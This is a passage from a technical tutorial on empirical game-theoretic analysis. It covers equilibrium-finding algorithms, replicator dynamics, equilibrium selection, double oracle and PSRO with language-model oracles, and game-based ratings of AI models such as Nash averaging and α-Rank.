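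3. The seller now moves probability from honesty to overstating. When the probability of overstating reaches 1/5, verifying becomes as good as trusting for the buyer.

Every strategy in use is now a best response, including verifying, so the algorithm has found the equilibrium.

In a nondegenerate game, the path can continue in only one way at each step. It therefore can't return to a point it has already visited, and it must end at an equilibrium. Von Stengel uses the same argument to prove that every nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria.

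Starting with a different strategy as the exception may lead to a different equilibrium, but these paths don't always reach every equilibrium. Von Stengel describes a game by Robert Wilson with three strategies per player, in which every start leads to the same equilibrium and two others cannot be reached. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) shows that this also happens in *rank-1* games, a slight generalisation of zero-sum games.

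The path that Lemke-Howson follows can also be very long, and researchers have constructed games in which its length grows exponentially with the number of strategies. However, these games need such precise payoffs that Ickstadt and colleagues think they are unlikely to arise in practice. According to *An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008), in earlier tests a search through supports was faster when the equilibrium supports were small and similar in size, and Lemke-Howson was faster when they were of medium size.

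### More than two roles

These methods depend on a role's expected payoff being linear in the other role's probabilities. A third role breaks this. Suppose the platform becomes a player and audits descriptions with probability r, correcting any overstatement before the sale. If the seller overstates with probability q, an overstatement reaches the buyer with probability q(1 − r). Trusting then earns the buyer 4 − 6q(1 − r) and verifying earns 3 − q(1 − r), so the buyer is indifferent when

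q(1 − r) = 1/5.

Without audits, this gives q = 1/5 as before. With audits, many pairs of q and r satisfy the equation, so the analyst has to combine it with the conditions for the seller and the platform. As von Stengel notes, games with more than two players lead to polynomial equations, which are much harder to solve than linear ones.

Having several players in each role causes the same problem. In the market with seven buyers and four sellers, a seller faces 120 possible combinations of buyers' strategies and ten combinations of the other sellers' strategies. The seller's expected payoff is a sum of 1,200 terms, each containing a product of ten probabilities. Analysts usually solve games like this with an iterative search.

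### Two populations that adapt

The most common search in empirical game-theoretic analysis uses replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average. When roles differ, each role needs its own population. Let A and B be the tables of buyer and seller payoffs, with a row for each buyer strategy and a column for each seller strategy. Let xᵢ be the share of buyers who use strategy i, and yⱼ the share of sellers who use strategy j. Wellman and colleagues give the equations as

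dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy],

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy].

In the first equation, (Ay)ᵢ is the payoff to buyers who use strategy i, and xᵀAy is the average payoff of all buyers. The second equation contains the corresponding payoffs for sellers.

In the original example, let p be the share of buyers who verify and q the share of sellers who overstate. The equations become

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 1),

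dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3 − 5p).

Suppose both populations start evenly split. The share of overstating is above 1/5, so verification spreads. Once more than 3/5 of buyers verify, overstating is no longer profitable and declines. When its share falls below 1/5, verification is no longer worth its cost and declines too. Once fewer than 3/5 of buyers verify, overstating grows again.

Play returns exactly to where it started, because the quantity p³(1 − p)²q(1 − q)⁴ never changes. To check this, differentiate its logarithm, which gives

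(3 − 5p)(5q − 1) + (1 − 5q)(3 − 5p) = 0.

The quantity is largest at the equilibrium, and play follows a closed curve around that point. When play starts from the even split, verification ranges between about 29% and 86%, and overstating between about 3% and 52%.

The averages of p and q over a full circuit still equal their equilibrium values. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes at rate 5q − 1 and returns to its starting value after each circuit, so q must average 1/5. By the same argument, p averages 3/5. An analyst who looked only at averages would see the equilibrium even though play never settles there.

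This is typical of games with two populations. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) treats their dynamics as conservative systems, like those physicists use to describe motion without friction. With a suitable rescaling of time, a group of nearby starting points keeps the same volume as it moves, so the points can't all converge on a mixed equilibrium that uses every strategy.

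When replicator dynamics is used as a search algorithm, each step multiplies a strategy's probability by 1 + α(payoff − average payoff), where α is a small positive number. In the example, each step follows a straight line tangent to the curve and ends slightly outside it, so the search spirals away from the equilibrium.

Analysts therefore run the search from many starting points, keep the profiles with low regret, and have another solver ready. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) recommends also running gradient descent, which adjusts the probabilities to reduce the total gain from switching strategies. Neither method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and in large symmetric games the two often found sets of equilibria that only partly overlapped.

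### Which equilibria are stable

A population is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of "mutants" playing a different strategy can't spread. In a symmetric game, a mixture can be stable because mutants also meet each other. A mutant strategy may do as well as the mixture against the existing population, but if it does worse against other mutants than the mixture does, it dies out.

With distinct roles, buyers never meet other buyers, so this protection disappears. At the equilibrium of the example, a group of buyers who always trust earns 2.8, the same as other buyers, so nothing reduces their share. Their arrival lowers the rate of verification below 3/5, which makes overstating profitable and starts the cycle.

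The same problem affects every mixed equilibrium, because a player can switch among the strategies in their role's support and earn the same. Stability therefore requires a *strict* equilibrium, in which any player who switches alone earns less. A strict equilibrium must be pure, and the buyer and seller game has no pure equilibrium, so none of its equilibria is stable. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) uses this equivalence between strict and evolutionarily stable equilibria in games with two roles.

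### Splitting the game into two symmetric games

Two-population dynamics are hard to draw when roles have three or more strategies, because the direction one population moves depends on the other's current state. Tuyls and colleagues showed how to locate the equilibria by studying two simpler games with one population each.

Suppose both roles have the same number of strategies, and number them. Take mixtures x for the buyer and y for the seller that use the same numbered strategies. The theorem states that (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game if and only if

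- y is an equilibrium of the one-population game with payoffs A, and
- x is an equilibrium of the one-population game with payoffs Bᵀ, which is B with its rows and columns swapped.

The buyer's payoffs therefore determine the seller's mixture, as in the penalty example. At an equilibrium of the original game, all the strategies the buyer uses have the same expected payoff against the seller's mixture y, and no other buyer strategy does better. If y and the buyer's mixture x put positive probability on the same numbered strategies, y is a best response to itself in the game with payoffs A.

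In the buyer and seller example, let strategy 1 be verifying for the buyer and honesty for the seller, and let strategy 2 be trusting and overstating. The two games are:

| | Payoffs A: against 1 | Payoffs A: against 2 | Payoffs Bᵀ: against 1 | Payoffs Bᵀ: against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 4 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

The first game has one equilibrium, in which 1/5 of the population plays strategy 2. The second has three, in which nobody, 2/5 of the population or everybody plays strategy 2. Only the 2/5 equilibrium uses both strategies, as the first game's equilibrium does. Combining these two gives the familiar equilibrium, in which the seller overstates 1/5 of the time and the buyer trusts 2/5 of the time.

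If one role has fewer strategies than the other, the analyst can add dummy strategies with payoffs so low that no player would use them. To find equilibria in which the roles use differently numbered strategies, the analyst renumbers one role's strategies and repeats the analysis. In a nondegenerate game, trying every numbering finds all the equilibria, but there are 3,628,800 ways to number ten strategies.

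Tuyls and colleagues applied the method to a payoff table with three strategies per player, which PSRO had produced for Leduc poker, a small version of poker. The first one-population game had one equilibrium. The second had three, only one of which matched the first game's. In the resulting equilibrium, the first player uses two strategies with probabilities 0.83 and 0.17, and the second player uses two with probabilities 0.32 and 0.68.

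The decomposition finds equilibria, but Tuyls and colleagues warn that it does not describe how play changes when it is not at equilibrium. In the first game in the table above, replicator dynamics converges to 1/5 from any mixed starting point. Populations of buyers and sellers that followed the two-population equations would cycle instead of converging.

### When each role prefers a different equilibrium

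The two friends choosing between concerts have the opposite problem, with too many stable outcomes. If they meet, the friend who prefers that concert earns 3 and the other earns 2, while both earn 0 if they separate. Meeting at either concert is a strict equilibrium. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average, which is less than either earns in the other two equilibria.

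The friends also can't choose their equilibria separately. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both earn zero. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because strategies from different equilibria always combine into another equilibrium.

An analyst who wants a single prediction needs a selection rule. To see how such rules can disagree, suppose the Bach fan also earns 1 from hearing Bach alone, and the Stravinsky fan's payoff from hearing Stravinsky together rises to 4. The Bach fan's payoff comes first:

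| | Stravinsky fan goes to Bach | Stravinsky fan goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Bach fan goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The mixed equilibrium now sends the Bach fan to Bach with probability 2/3 and the Stravinsky fan to Bach with probability 1/4. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Mixed | Mixed |
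| Risk dominance | Tie, 6 to 6 | Bach, 6 to 4 |
| Total welfare | Tie, 5 to 5 | Stravinsky, 6 to 5 |
| Basin size | Tie, 50% each | Bach, about 53% to 47% |

*Maximum entropy* selects the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly. It assumes the analyst has no reason to favour any strategy, so it suits neutral comparisons better than predictions. Here it selects the equilibrium with the lowest payoffs for both friends. Adding a copy of an existing strategy can also change the result.

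*Risk dominance*, a rule due to Harsanyi and Selten, compares what each player would lose by deviating alone from each pure equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product of losses. In the changed game, the Bach fan would lose 3 and the Stravinsky fan 2 by deviating from Bach, for a product of 6. They would lose 1 and 4 by deviating from Stravinsky, for a product of 4, so the rule selects Bach. The rule assumes that players are unsure which equilibrium the others expect and prefer the one where a mistake is less dangerous. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice.

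*Total welfare* depends on the scale of each player's payoffs. Multiplying the Bach fan's payoffs by ten makes the totals 32 for Bach and 24 for Stravinsky, which reverses the choice. The rule assumes that the payoffs share a common unit and that the players can somehow agree on the outcome with the highest total.

An equilibrium's *basin size* is the share of starting points from which play reaches it. The figures in the table assume replicator dynamics and equally likely starting points. They also depend on how fast each player adapts. Bach's share rises to almost 75% if the Bach fan adapts much faster, and falls to about 33% if the Stravinsky fan does. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a constant speeds up that player's adaptation in the replicator equations, so it can change the basins without changing the equilibria.

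Another approach adds rare random changes of strategy to the learning process and measures how often each profile occurs in the long run. Wellman and colleagues explain that this gives a unique answer. α-Rank uses a version of this method to rate models.

### Correlated equilibrium

The friends could also toss a coin and both go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. In the original game, they would each earn 2.5 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to use, and no player can gain by disobeying.

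In a two-player game, let P(i, j) be the probability that the mediator recommends strategy i to the buyer and j to the seller. The buyer will follow every recommendation if, for all strategies i and i′,

Σⱼ P(i, j)[u(i, j) − u(i′, j)] ≥ 0,

where u is the buyer's payoff. The seller has similar conditions. They are all linear in P, and they stay linear with any number of roles, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium even when the equations for a Nash equilibrium are polynomial. The analyst can also choose a goal, such as the highest total welfare.

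A mediator doesn't always help. In the original buyer and seller game, write a for the probability of recommending "verify" and "honest", b for "verify" and "overstate", c for "trust" and "honest", and d for "trust" and "overstate". The conditions are

a ≤ 4b, 2b ≤ 3d, 4d ≤ c and 3c ≤ 2a.

Together, the inequalities give a ≤ 4b ≤ 6d ≤ 1.5c ≤ a, so a, 4b, 6d and 1.5c must all be equal. The only solution is the original equilibrium, in which the two roles randomise independently.

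Correlated equilibrium requires a source of signals that both sides can observe or trust, such as the platform they trade on. Two agents built on the same model may behave in correlated ways without such a source, but their behaviour isn't necessarily an equilibrium, because either agent might still gain by changing its strategy.

### What to report

A study should list all the equilibria it found, with the mixture and payoff for each role, and say whether its solver finds every equilibrium or only some. For an iterative search, it should also report the number of starting points, how the analyst chose them, and how many led to each equilibrium. In the changed concert game, replicator dynamics from 100 random starts would reach Bach about 53 times and Stravinsky about 47 times, and would almost certainly miss the mixed equilibrium. Finding an even number of equilibria in a nondegenerate two-player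 game is a sign that at least one is missing.

The analyst should also report each equilibrium's regret by role and the tolerance used to accept it. If the analyst relies on one equilibrium, they should name the selection rule and say which conclusions hold in the others. In the changed concert game, for example, the friends always meet in two of the three equilibria, but only 5/12 of the time in the third.

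## Searching for strategies the table leaves out

If the analyst left out a better strategy, an equilibrium of the table can have regret in the base game, as in the buyer's warranty example. Adding that strategy can also change how every role behaves.

### A seller's guarantee

Suppose the seller in the running example can also guarantee the goods, at a higher price. The guarantee earns the seller 3 whatever the buyer does:

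| | Seller is honest | Seller overstates | Seller guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer verifies** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 2.5, 3 |
| **Buyer trusts** | 4, 2 | −2, 5 | 3.5, 3 |

The seller earns 2 in the old equilibrium but would earn 3 by switching to the guarantee, so the old equilibrium now has a regret of 1.

The guarantee always earns the seller more than plain honesty, so honest selling disappears from the new equilibrium. The seller mixes the guarantee with overstating. If the buyer verifies with probability p, the seller is indifferent between the two when 5(1 − p) = 3, which gives p = 2/5. If the seller overstates with probability q and otherwise offers the guarantee, verifying earns the buyer 2.5 − 0.5q and trusting earns 3.5 − 5.5q. These are equal at q = 1/5, so the seller offers the guarantee 4/5 of the time. The seller's payoff rises from 2 to 3, and the buyer's falls from 2.8 to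 2.4.

The rate of overstating happens to stay the same, but most sellers no longer choose plain honesty. The earlier conclusion that most of them do held under every change to the seller's payoff in the sensitivity analysis, which varied the numbers in the table but not the strategies.

### Double oracle

*Double oracle*, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, automates the search for missing strategies. An *oracle* here is a procedure that takes the other role's mixture and returns a best response from all the strategies the simulator allows. With two roles, the method works as follows:

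1. Solve the current table.
2. Find each role's best response to the other role's equilibrium mixture.
3. Stop if neither response earns more than the role earns already. Otherwise, add the responses that do.
4. Simulate the new row and column, and return to step 1.

Suppose the analyst starts the example with only a verifying buyer and an honest seller. Three passes find the equilibrium:

| Pass | Equilibrium of the table | Buyer's best response | Seller's best response | Regret in the base game |
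|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify, honest | Trust, gains 1 | Guarantee, gains 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Trust, guarantee | No gain | Overstate, gains 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Verify 2/5, overstate 1/5 | No gain | No gain | 0 |

If the base game has finitely many strategies and the oracle is exact, the loop must end, because every pass except the last adds a strategy. The final profile is an equilibrium of both the table and the base game.

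The base game may have other equilibria that the loop never finds. For example, suppose the analyst starts the concert game with both friends going to Bach. Neither gains by switching, so the loop stops immediately and Stravinsky never enters the table. Starting with Stravinsky gives the opposite result. Because the starting strategies can determine which role the game seems to favour, the analyst should run the loop from several different starting points. Wellman and colleagues report that the oracle can also maximise something other than the role's own payoff, which can steer the search towards equilibria with particular qualities.

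### Policy-space response oracles

An exact best response is rarely available when strategies are trained policies. Analysts began using approximate searches in the 2000s. In 2006, Phelps and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find new bidding strategies for an auction, and a few years later Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find strategies that beat earlier hand-written ones. PSRO also uses reinforcement learning, in its case to train neural networks.

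On each pass, the analyst freezes the existing policies. To train a new buyer, the analyst repeatedly draws a seller from a chosen mixture, runs a deal, and adjusts the buyer's network to raise its average payoff. A new seller trains against a mixture of buyers in the same way. If the table has k strategies per role, adding one to each role creates 2k + 1 new pairs to simulate.

The mixture used in training does not have to be a Nash equilibrium. In PSRO, a *meta-strategy solver* is the rule that turns the current table into a mixture for each role to train against. Some choices of rule reproduce older methods:

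| Rule | Opponents in training | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Strategies in the equilibrium's support | Double oracle |
| Uniform | All strategies so far, equally often | Fictitious play |
| Latest strategy | Only the newest strategy | Self-play |
| Projected replicator dynamics | All strategies so far, each with at least a minimum probability | None |

Lanctot and colleagues, who introduced PSRO, argued that a policy trained to respond to a Nash equilibrium can *overfit*, doing well against that equilibrium but badly against other opponents. In the second pass above, for instance, the equilibrium seller always offers the guarantee. A buyer who trains only against this seller never sees an overstated description, so it doesn't learn how to react to one. Projected replicator dynamics addresses this by keeping every earlier opponent in training. It also limits how much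 the mixture changes between passes, which makes new policies less likely to lose what earlier ones learned.

Jordan and colleagues showed in 2010 that adding strategies that respond to the current equilibrium can also be a slow way to search. In a simple auction, even adding random strategies could speed up the search substantially.

Another problem can arise when roles have different information. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), two teams play a capture-the-flag game in which only one team knows a hidden fact. A Nash equilibrium optimises the uninformed team's average payoff for given odds of that fact, but it offers no guarantee if the informed team can change those odds.

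No meta-strategy solver is known to be best for every game. Other variants of PSRO change the training or the table rather than the solver. Some reward new policies for differing from earlier ones. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman store the empirical game as a simplified tree whose branches stand for learned policies. The tree preserves some of the order of moves, which an ordinary payoff table leaves out.

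### Why regret can rise

In the double oracle example, the equilibrium's regret in the base game rose from 1 to 2 before it reached zero. Wellman and colleagues give a four-strategy example from Jordan and colleagues in which it rises twice. Both players have the same strategies, and each earns:

| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
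| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the table contains only strategy 1, both players use it, and either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. After the analyst adds strategy 2, both players use that, and the regret rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The regret falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4. Double oracle would avoid the problem here because its first response to strategy 1 is strategy 4.

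The equilibrium's regret is therefore an unreliable measure of how good the table's strategies are. Jordan and colleagues proposed looking instead at the *minimum-regret constrained profile*, the one with the lowest regret in the base game among profiles that use only strategies in the table.

In the second pass of the double oracle example, the seller can be honest or offer the guarantee. At the minimum-regret profile, the seller always offers the guarantee. If the buyer verifies with probability p, the buyer's regret is p, because verifying guaranteed goods costs 1. The seller could earn 5(1 − p) instead of 3 by overstating, so the seller's regret is 2 − 5p. The two regrets are equal at p = 1/3, where the profile has a regret of 1/3, compared with 2 for the equilibrium of the same table.

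Adding strategies can't raise this minimum, since all the old profiles remain available. Over the three passes it falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0. In the four-strategy example, it stays at 3 until strategy 4 enters the table. It reaches zero exactly when the table contains an equilibrium of the base game.

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, recommend this profile for judging how well a table covers the strategies that matter. Finding it takes a lot of computation, because the analyst must calculate best responses in the base game for every candidate profile. It is also not necessarily a good mixture to train against. Wellman and colleagues report that other choices sometimes worked better, and that a compromise between this profile and the equilibrium performed well across games.

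### Comparing search methods

A meta-strategy solver can guide the search and also select the profile whose regret the analyst reports. Wang and colleagues argue that an analyst comparing search methods should use the same solver to select the profile for each method. Otherwise, a method can look better because of its solver rather than the strategies it found.

In their zero-sum example, two players have the same three strategies. Strategy C beats A by 3, B beats C by 2, and B beats A by 0.1. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with A and then add C, so after two passes they have identical tables. Double oracle reports the Nash equilibrium, in which both players use C. Its regret is 2, because B beats C by 2. Fictitious play reports an even mixture of A and C. The best response to this is C, which earns 1.5, so the regret is only 1.5. Fictitious play therefore appears to be ahead:

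| Regret of either player | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle, Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious play, its own average | 3 | 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Fictitious play, Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the Nash equilibrium as the solver for both, double oracle is faster. It adds B after the second pass, while fictitious play finds C again and adds nothing new until the next pass.

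Wang and colleagues found that many earlier studies of PSRO evaluated each method with that method's own solver, as did the published code in OpenSpiel, a software library for games research. The common solver also has to take the whole table into account, because one that always selects the latest strategy would give little information about the others.

### When one role gets a better search

Roles with different strategies need separate searches, and one search may be more thorough than another. The equilibrium then depends on how thoroughly the analyst searched for each role, as well as on the situation being modeled.

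The running example has one missing strategy for each role, the buyer's warranty and the seller's guarantee. Suppose a buyer who insists on a warranty from a seller who already guarantees the goods earns 3, while the seller still earns 3. The result depends on which of the two strategies the analyst finds:

| Strategies found | Seller overstates | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
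| Neither | 1/5 | 2.80 | 2 |
| Buyer's warranty | 1/7 | 3.14 | 2 |
| Seller's guarantee | 1/5 | 2.40 | 3 |
| Both | 1/7 | 2.71 | 3 |

In the same market, an analyst who searched only for buyer strategies would estimate the buyer's payoff at 3.14, while one who searched only for seller strategies would estimate it at 2.40.

Search effort is unequal when one role has longer training, a larger network, a better prompt or more hand-written strategies to start from. Even if both roles have the same budget, coverage may be unequal because one role's problem may be harder. A seller might find a profitable lie in ten attempts, while the buyer needs thousands to learn a sequence of questions that exposes it. A study that stopped after 100 attempts per role would then make sellers look stronger than they are.

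### Testing each role separately

To detect unequal effort, the analyst can look for better responses to the final equilibrium, one role at a time. As *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains, exact regret is available only in small discrete games. In larger ones, the analyst has to train best responses and measure how much they gain. A good test has four steps:

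1. Freeze the equilibrium mixture of the other role.
2. Search for a better response from a fresh start, using a different method or language model from the one that built the table. Spend at least as much effort as the original search did.
3. Simulate the best candidate again with new random draws. The candidate with the highest average out of many was probably also lucky.
4. Repeat the test for the other role, and report each role's gain in its own unit.

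Suppose the original search found the seller's guarantee but not the buyer's warranty. At the resulting equilibrium, a new search finds no better strategy for the seller, but it finds the warranty for the buyer, which earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. This is 0.2 more than the buyer's current 2.4, which shows that the original search didn't explore the buyer's strategies enough. The analyst should add the warranty and solve the game again, because they can't tell from the size of the gain which conclusions will change.

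The gain a search finds is a lower bound on regret, because a longer search might find more. It therefore helps to run the test with several search budgets. If the buyer's gain keeps growing with the search budget while the seller's has levelled off, the buyer's role needs more work.

A widely used test that takes less computation combines the strategies that several search methods generated and checks whether any of them beats the equilibrium. It can reveal a strategy that one method missed only if another method found it.

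### Language models that write new prompts

A language model can act as the oracle by writing the new strategies. Gemp and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of PSRO in which every new strategy is a prompt. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this version to pairs of roles with different payoffs and information.

In one of their games, a professor writes recommendation letters to a company. One third of the students are strong, but only the professor knows which ones. The company earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every student hired.

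In theory, if the professor commits to a policy that the company knows, the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, so the company loses nothing on average by hiring. Two thirds of the students get jobs, compared with one third if the letters are honest.

In the simulation, each role starts with a single prompt. On each pass, a language model proposes a new prompt for each role in response to the other role's current mixture of prompts. The loop ends when the model proposes nothing new, which is weaker evidence that no strategy is missing than an exhaustive search would provide. The company's prompt contains the key parts of the professor's prompt, so the company knows the professor's policy. In a simplified version, where every letter counts as either a recommendation or a rejection,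 the professor selectively withheld and blurred information, as the theory predicts.

The search gave the professor extra help. Safety training made the models less likely to hide information, so Li and colleagues had another model score how well each letter obscured the truth. The professor's model then revised its letters before the main loop. This may offset the effect of safety training, but it also makes the balance between the roles depend partly on the researchers' choice.

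### Language models that write programs

In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for two opposing roles. A solver program tackles an optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, and a generator program creates problems that are hard for the solver. The generator's payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answer is worse than a reference answer, and the solver's payoff is the negative of that.

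In each of the study's eight passes of the loop, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and revised a population of programs for each role, tested them against the other role's equilibrium mixture, and added the best one to the table. A fixed share of the test problems came from a basic generator, to stop the programs from specialising too early.

In one task, the solver packs items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. By the fourth pass, the equilibrium put most of its weight on a generator whose items looked easy to pack at first but later left awkward gaps. The next solver accepted a slightly worse fit for early items to keep more usable space.

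Ke and colleagues compared the final solvers with ones that the same kind of program search produced using a fixed source of problems. The table gives the average gap from the reference answer on a selection of the test sets:

| Test set | Fixed source of problems | Evolving generators |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, same type as the fixed source | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard problems with smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
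| Shortest tour, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, "X" benchmark | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The evolving generators helped on all of these, and helped most on the hard bin-packing problems. Ke and colleagues also tried a version that kept only the latest program for each role. On the shortest-tour problems, this version beat the fixed source but did worse than the version with the full table, so keeping the older strategies helped.

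These test problems came from outside the game, so the results on them are good evidence that the solvers improved. The study provides weaker evidence about the balance between the two roles. Ke and colleagues report how much each role could still gain by changing strategy, but they estimate this with the same search method that built the table. In bin packing, the search ran four rounds for solvers and two for generators, so if the generators appear to have little left to gain, the shorter search may be the reason. In the other two tasks, both roles had two rounds.

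Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, measured how much the quality of the search matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs to play 100 hands of Leduc poker, adding one program to the table on each of 20 passes. In one version, the model wrote each program in a single attempt. In another, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. A third version used AlphaEvolve, which evolves many programs in parallel. Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures against three opponents, one of which played close to a Nash equilibrium:

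| Search method | Average winnings | Largest average loss to any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |

With the same language model, better search methods found programs that won more and lost less. Both players in this study drew on the same set of programs, so neither had an advantage. But in a game with unequal roles, if one role's programs came from a single attempt per pass and the other's came from AlphaEvolve, the difference in search quality could look like an advantage of the role itself.

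The study also found signs of overfitting in a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. Including the five most-used opponents in the prompt generally worked better than including only those above a minimum probability. Hennes and colleagues suggest this was because the equilibrium often concentrated on one recent program, so the minimum left the model with a single opponent to beat. With single-attempt prompts, the largest average loss over 1,000 throws was 614 points when the prompt contained no information about opponents and 67 when it described them in words.

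## Rating AI models from an empirical game

Leaderboards usually rate each model by its average result over a set of opponents or test tasks. An analyst with a payoff table can instead solve it as a game and rate each model by how well it does against the opponents and tasks that appear in equilibrium.

### Why averages mislead

A strategy's average payoff depends on which opponents are in the table. In the buyer and seller example, honesty always earns the seller 2. Overstating earns 0 if the buyer verifies and 5 if the buyer trusts, an average of 2.5, so it ranks first. If the analyst adds another buyer strategy that always verifies, the average for overstating falls to 1.67 and honesty ranks first. Against the equilibrium buyer, who verifies three times in five, both strategies average 2.

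Duplicating test tasks causes the same problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. Averaging over roles also loses information, because an agent that buys very well but sells badly can score the same as one that does the reverse.

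The Elo system, which chess and many AI leaderboards use, gives each player a rating r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A rating system that gives each player a single number, such as Elo, can't represent a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

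### One player picks the model, another picks the task

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which treats evaluation as a zero-sum game between two players with different roles. One player picks a model, and the other picks a task. The first player earns the model's score on that task, and the second earns the negative of that score, so the second player looks for tasks on which the models do badly. A model's rating is its expected score on a task drawn from the equilibrium mixture.

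Here is an illustrative example with three models and three tasks, of which summarising is the easiest:

| Model | Summarise | Bargain | Detect fraud | Average | Average with "summarise" duplicated | Equilibrium rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 80 | 30 | 63 | 67 | 55 |
| B | 79 | 40 | 70 | 63 | 67 | 55 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

The task player never picks summarising, because choosing evenly between the other two tasks gives every model a lower score. If it picks bargaining with probability t, model A scores 30 + 50t and model B scores 70 − 30t. These are equal at t = 1/2, where A and B score 55 and C scores 40. The model player picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8.

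Duplicating the summarising task moves C from last to first by average score. The equilibrium ratings stay the same, because the task player already avoids that task and would avoid the copy too. Duplicating bargaining wouldn't change them either, since the two copies would split the original probability of 1/2. This insensitivity to duplicates is called *clone invariance*.

A model's rating can also be written as the gain from switching to it at equilibrium, which is 0 for A and B and −15 for C. Some papers call this gain the model's "regret", but here regret means the largest gain from switching to any model.

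Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. Many agents had beaten the human baseline on average, but under Nash averaging the human baseline tied for first place with the best agents. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that the set of games had too many that suited the agents of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills.

### What Nash averaging depends on

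Exact copies don't affect the ratings, but other changes to the pool do. If the analyst removes model A from the example, the task player always picks bargaining, and B and C tie at 40. B led C by 15 only because A made fraud detection worth testing.

The ratings also depend on the scale of each task. Suppose a more generous marking scheme adds 50 points to every model's bargaining score. No model has improved relative to another, but the task player now always picks fraud detection. The ratings become 30, 70 and 40, so A falls from joint first to last. Adding an impossible task, on which every model scores zero, would be even worse, because the task player would always pick it and all the models would tie.

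Ratings can also jump when payoffs change slightly. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents beat each other in a cycle and all have a rating of zero. When the payoffs shift enough in the first agent's favour to turn its narrow losses to the third into narrow wins, the second agent's rating drops from zero to a level equivalent to winning 18% of its games. Near such a point, a small sampling error could have the same effect.

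*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when data on many are available, and that clone invariance leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The objection is serious if the analyst knows what the models will be used for. For example, a company whose customers mostly want summaries should give summarising a high weight. Nash averaging is more useful when nobody knows which tasks will matter, or when an opponent will choose them.

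### α-Rank

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) covers games with any number of roles and any payoffs. It rates strategies by how often evolving populations use them, instead of solving for a Nash equilibrium.

Each role has its own population of m individuals, who all start with the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches to a different strategy, and the others may copy it. The new strategy either takes over that population or dies out before another one appears, so between these episodes the populations always form a pure profile. If the new strategy changes the payoff by g, it takes over with probability

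ρ(g) = (1 − e^(−αg)) / (1 − e^(−αmg)),

or 1/m if g is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.

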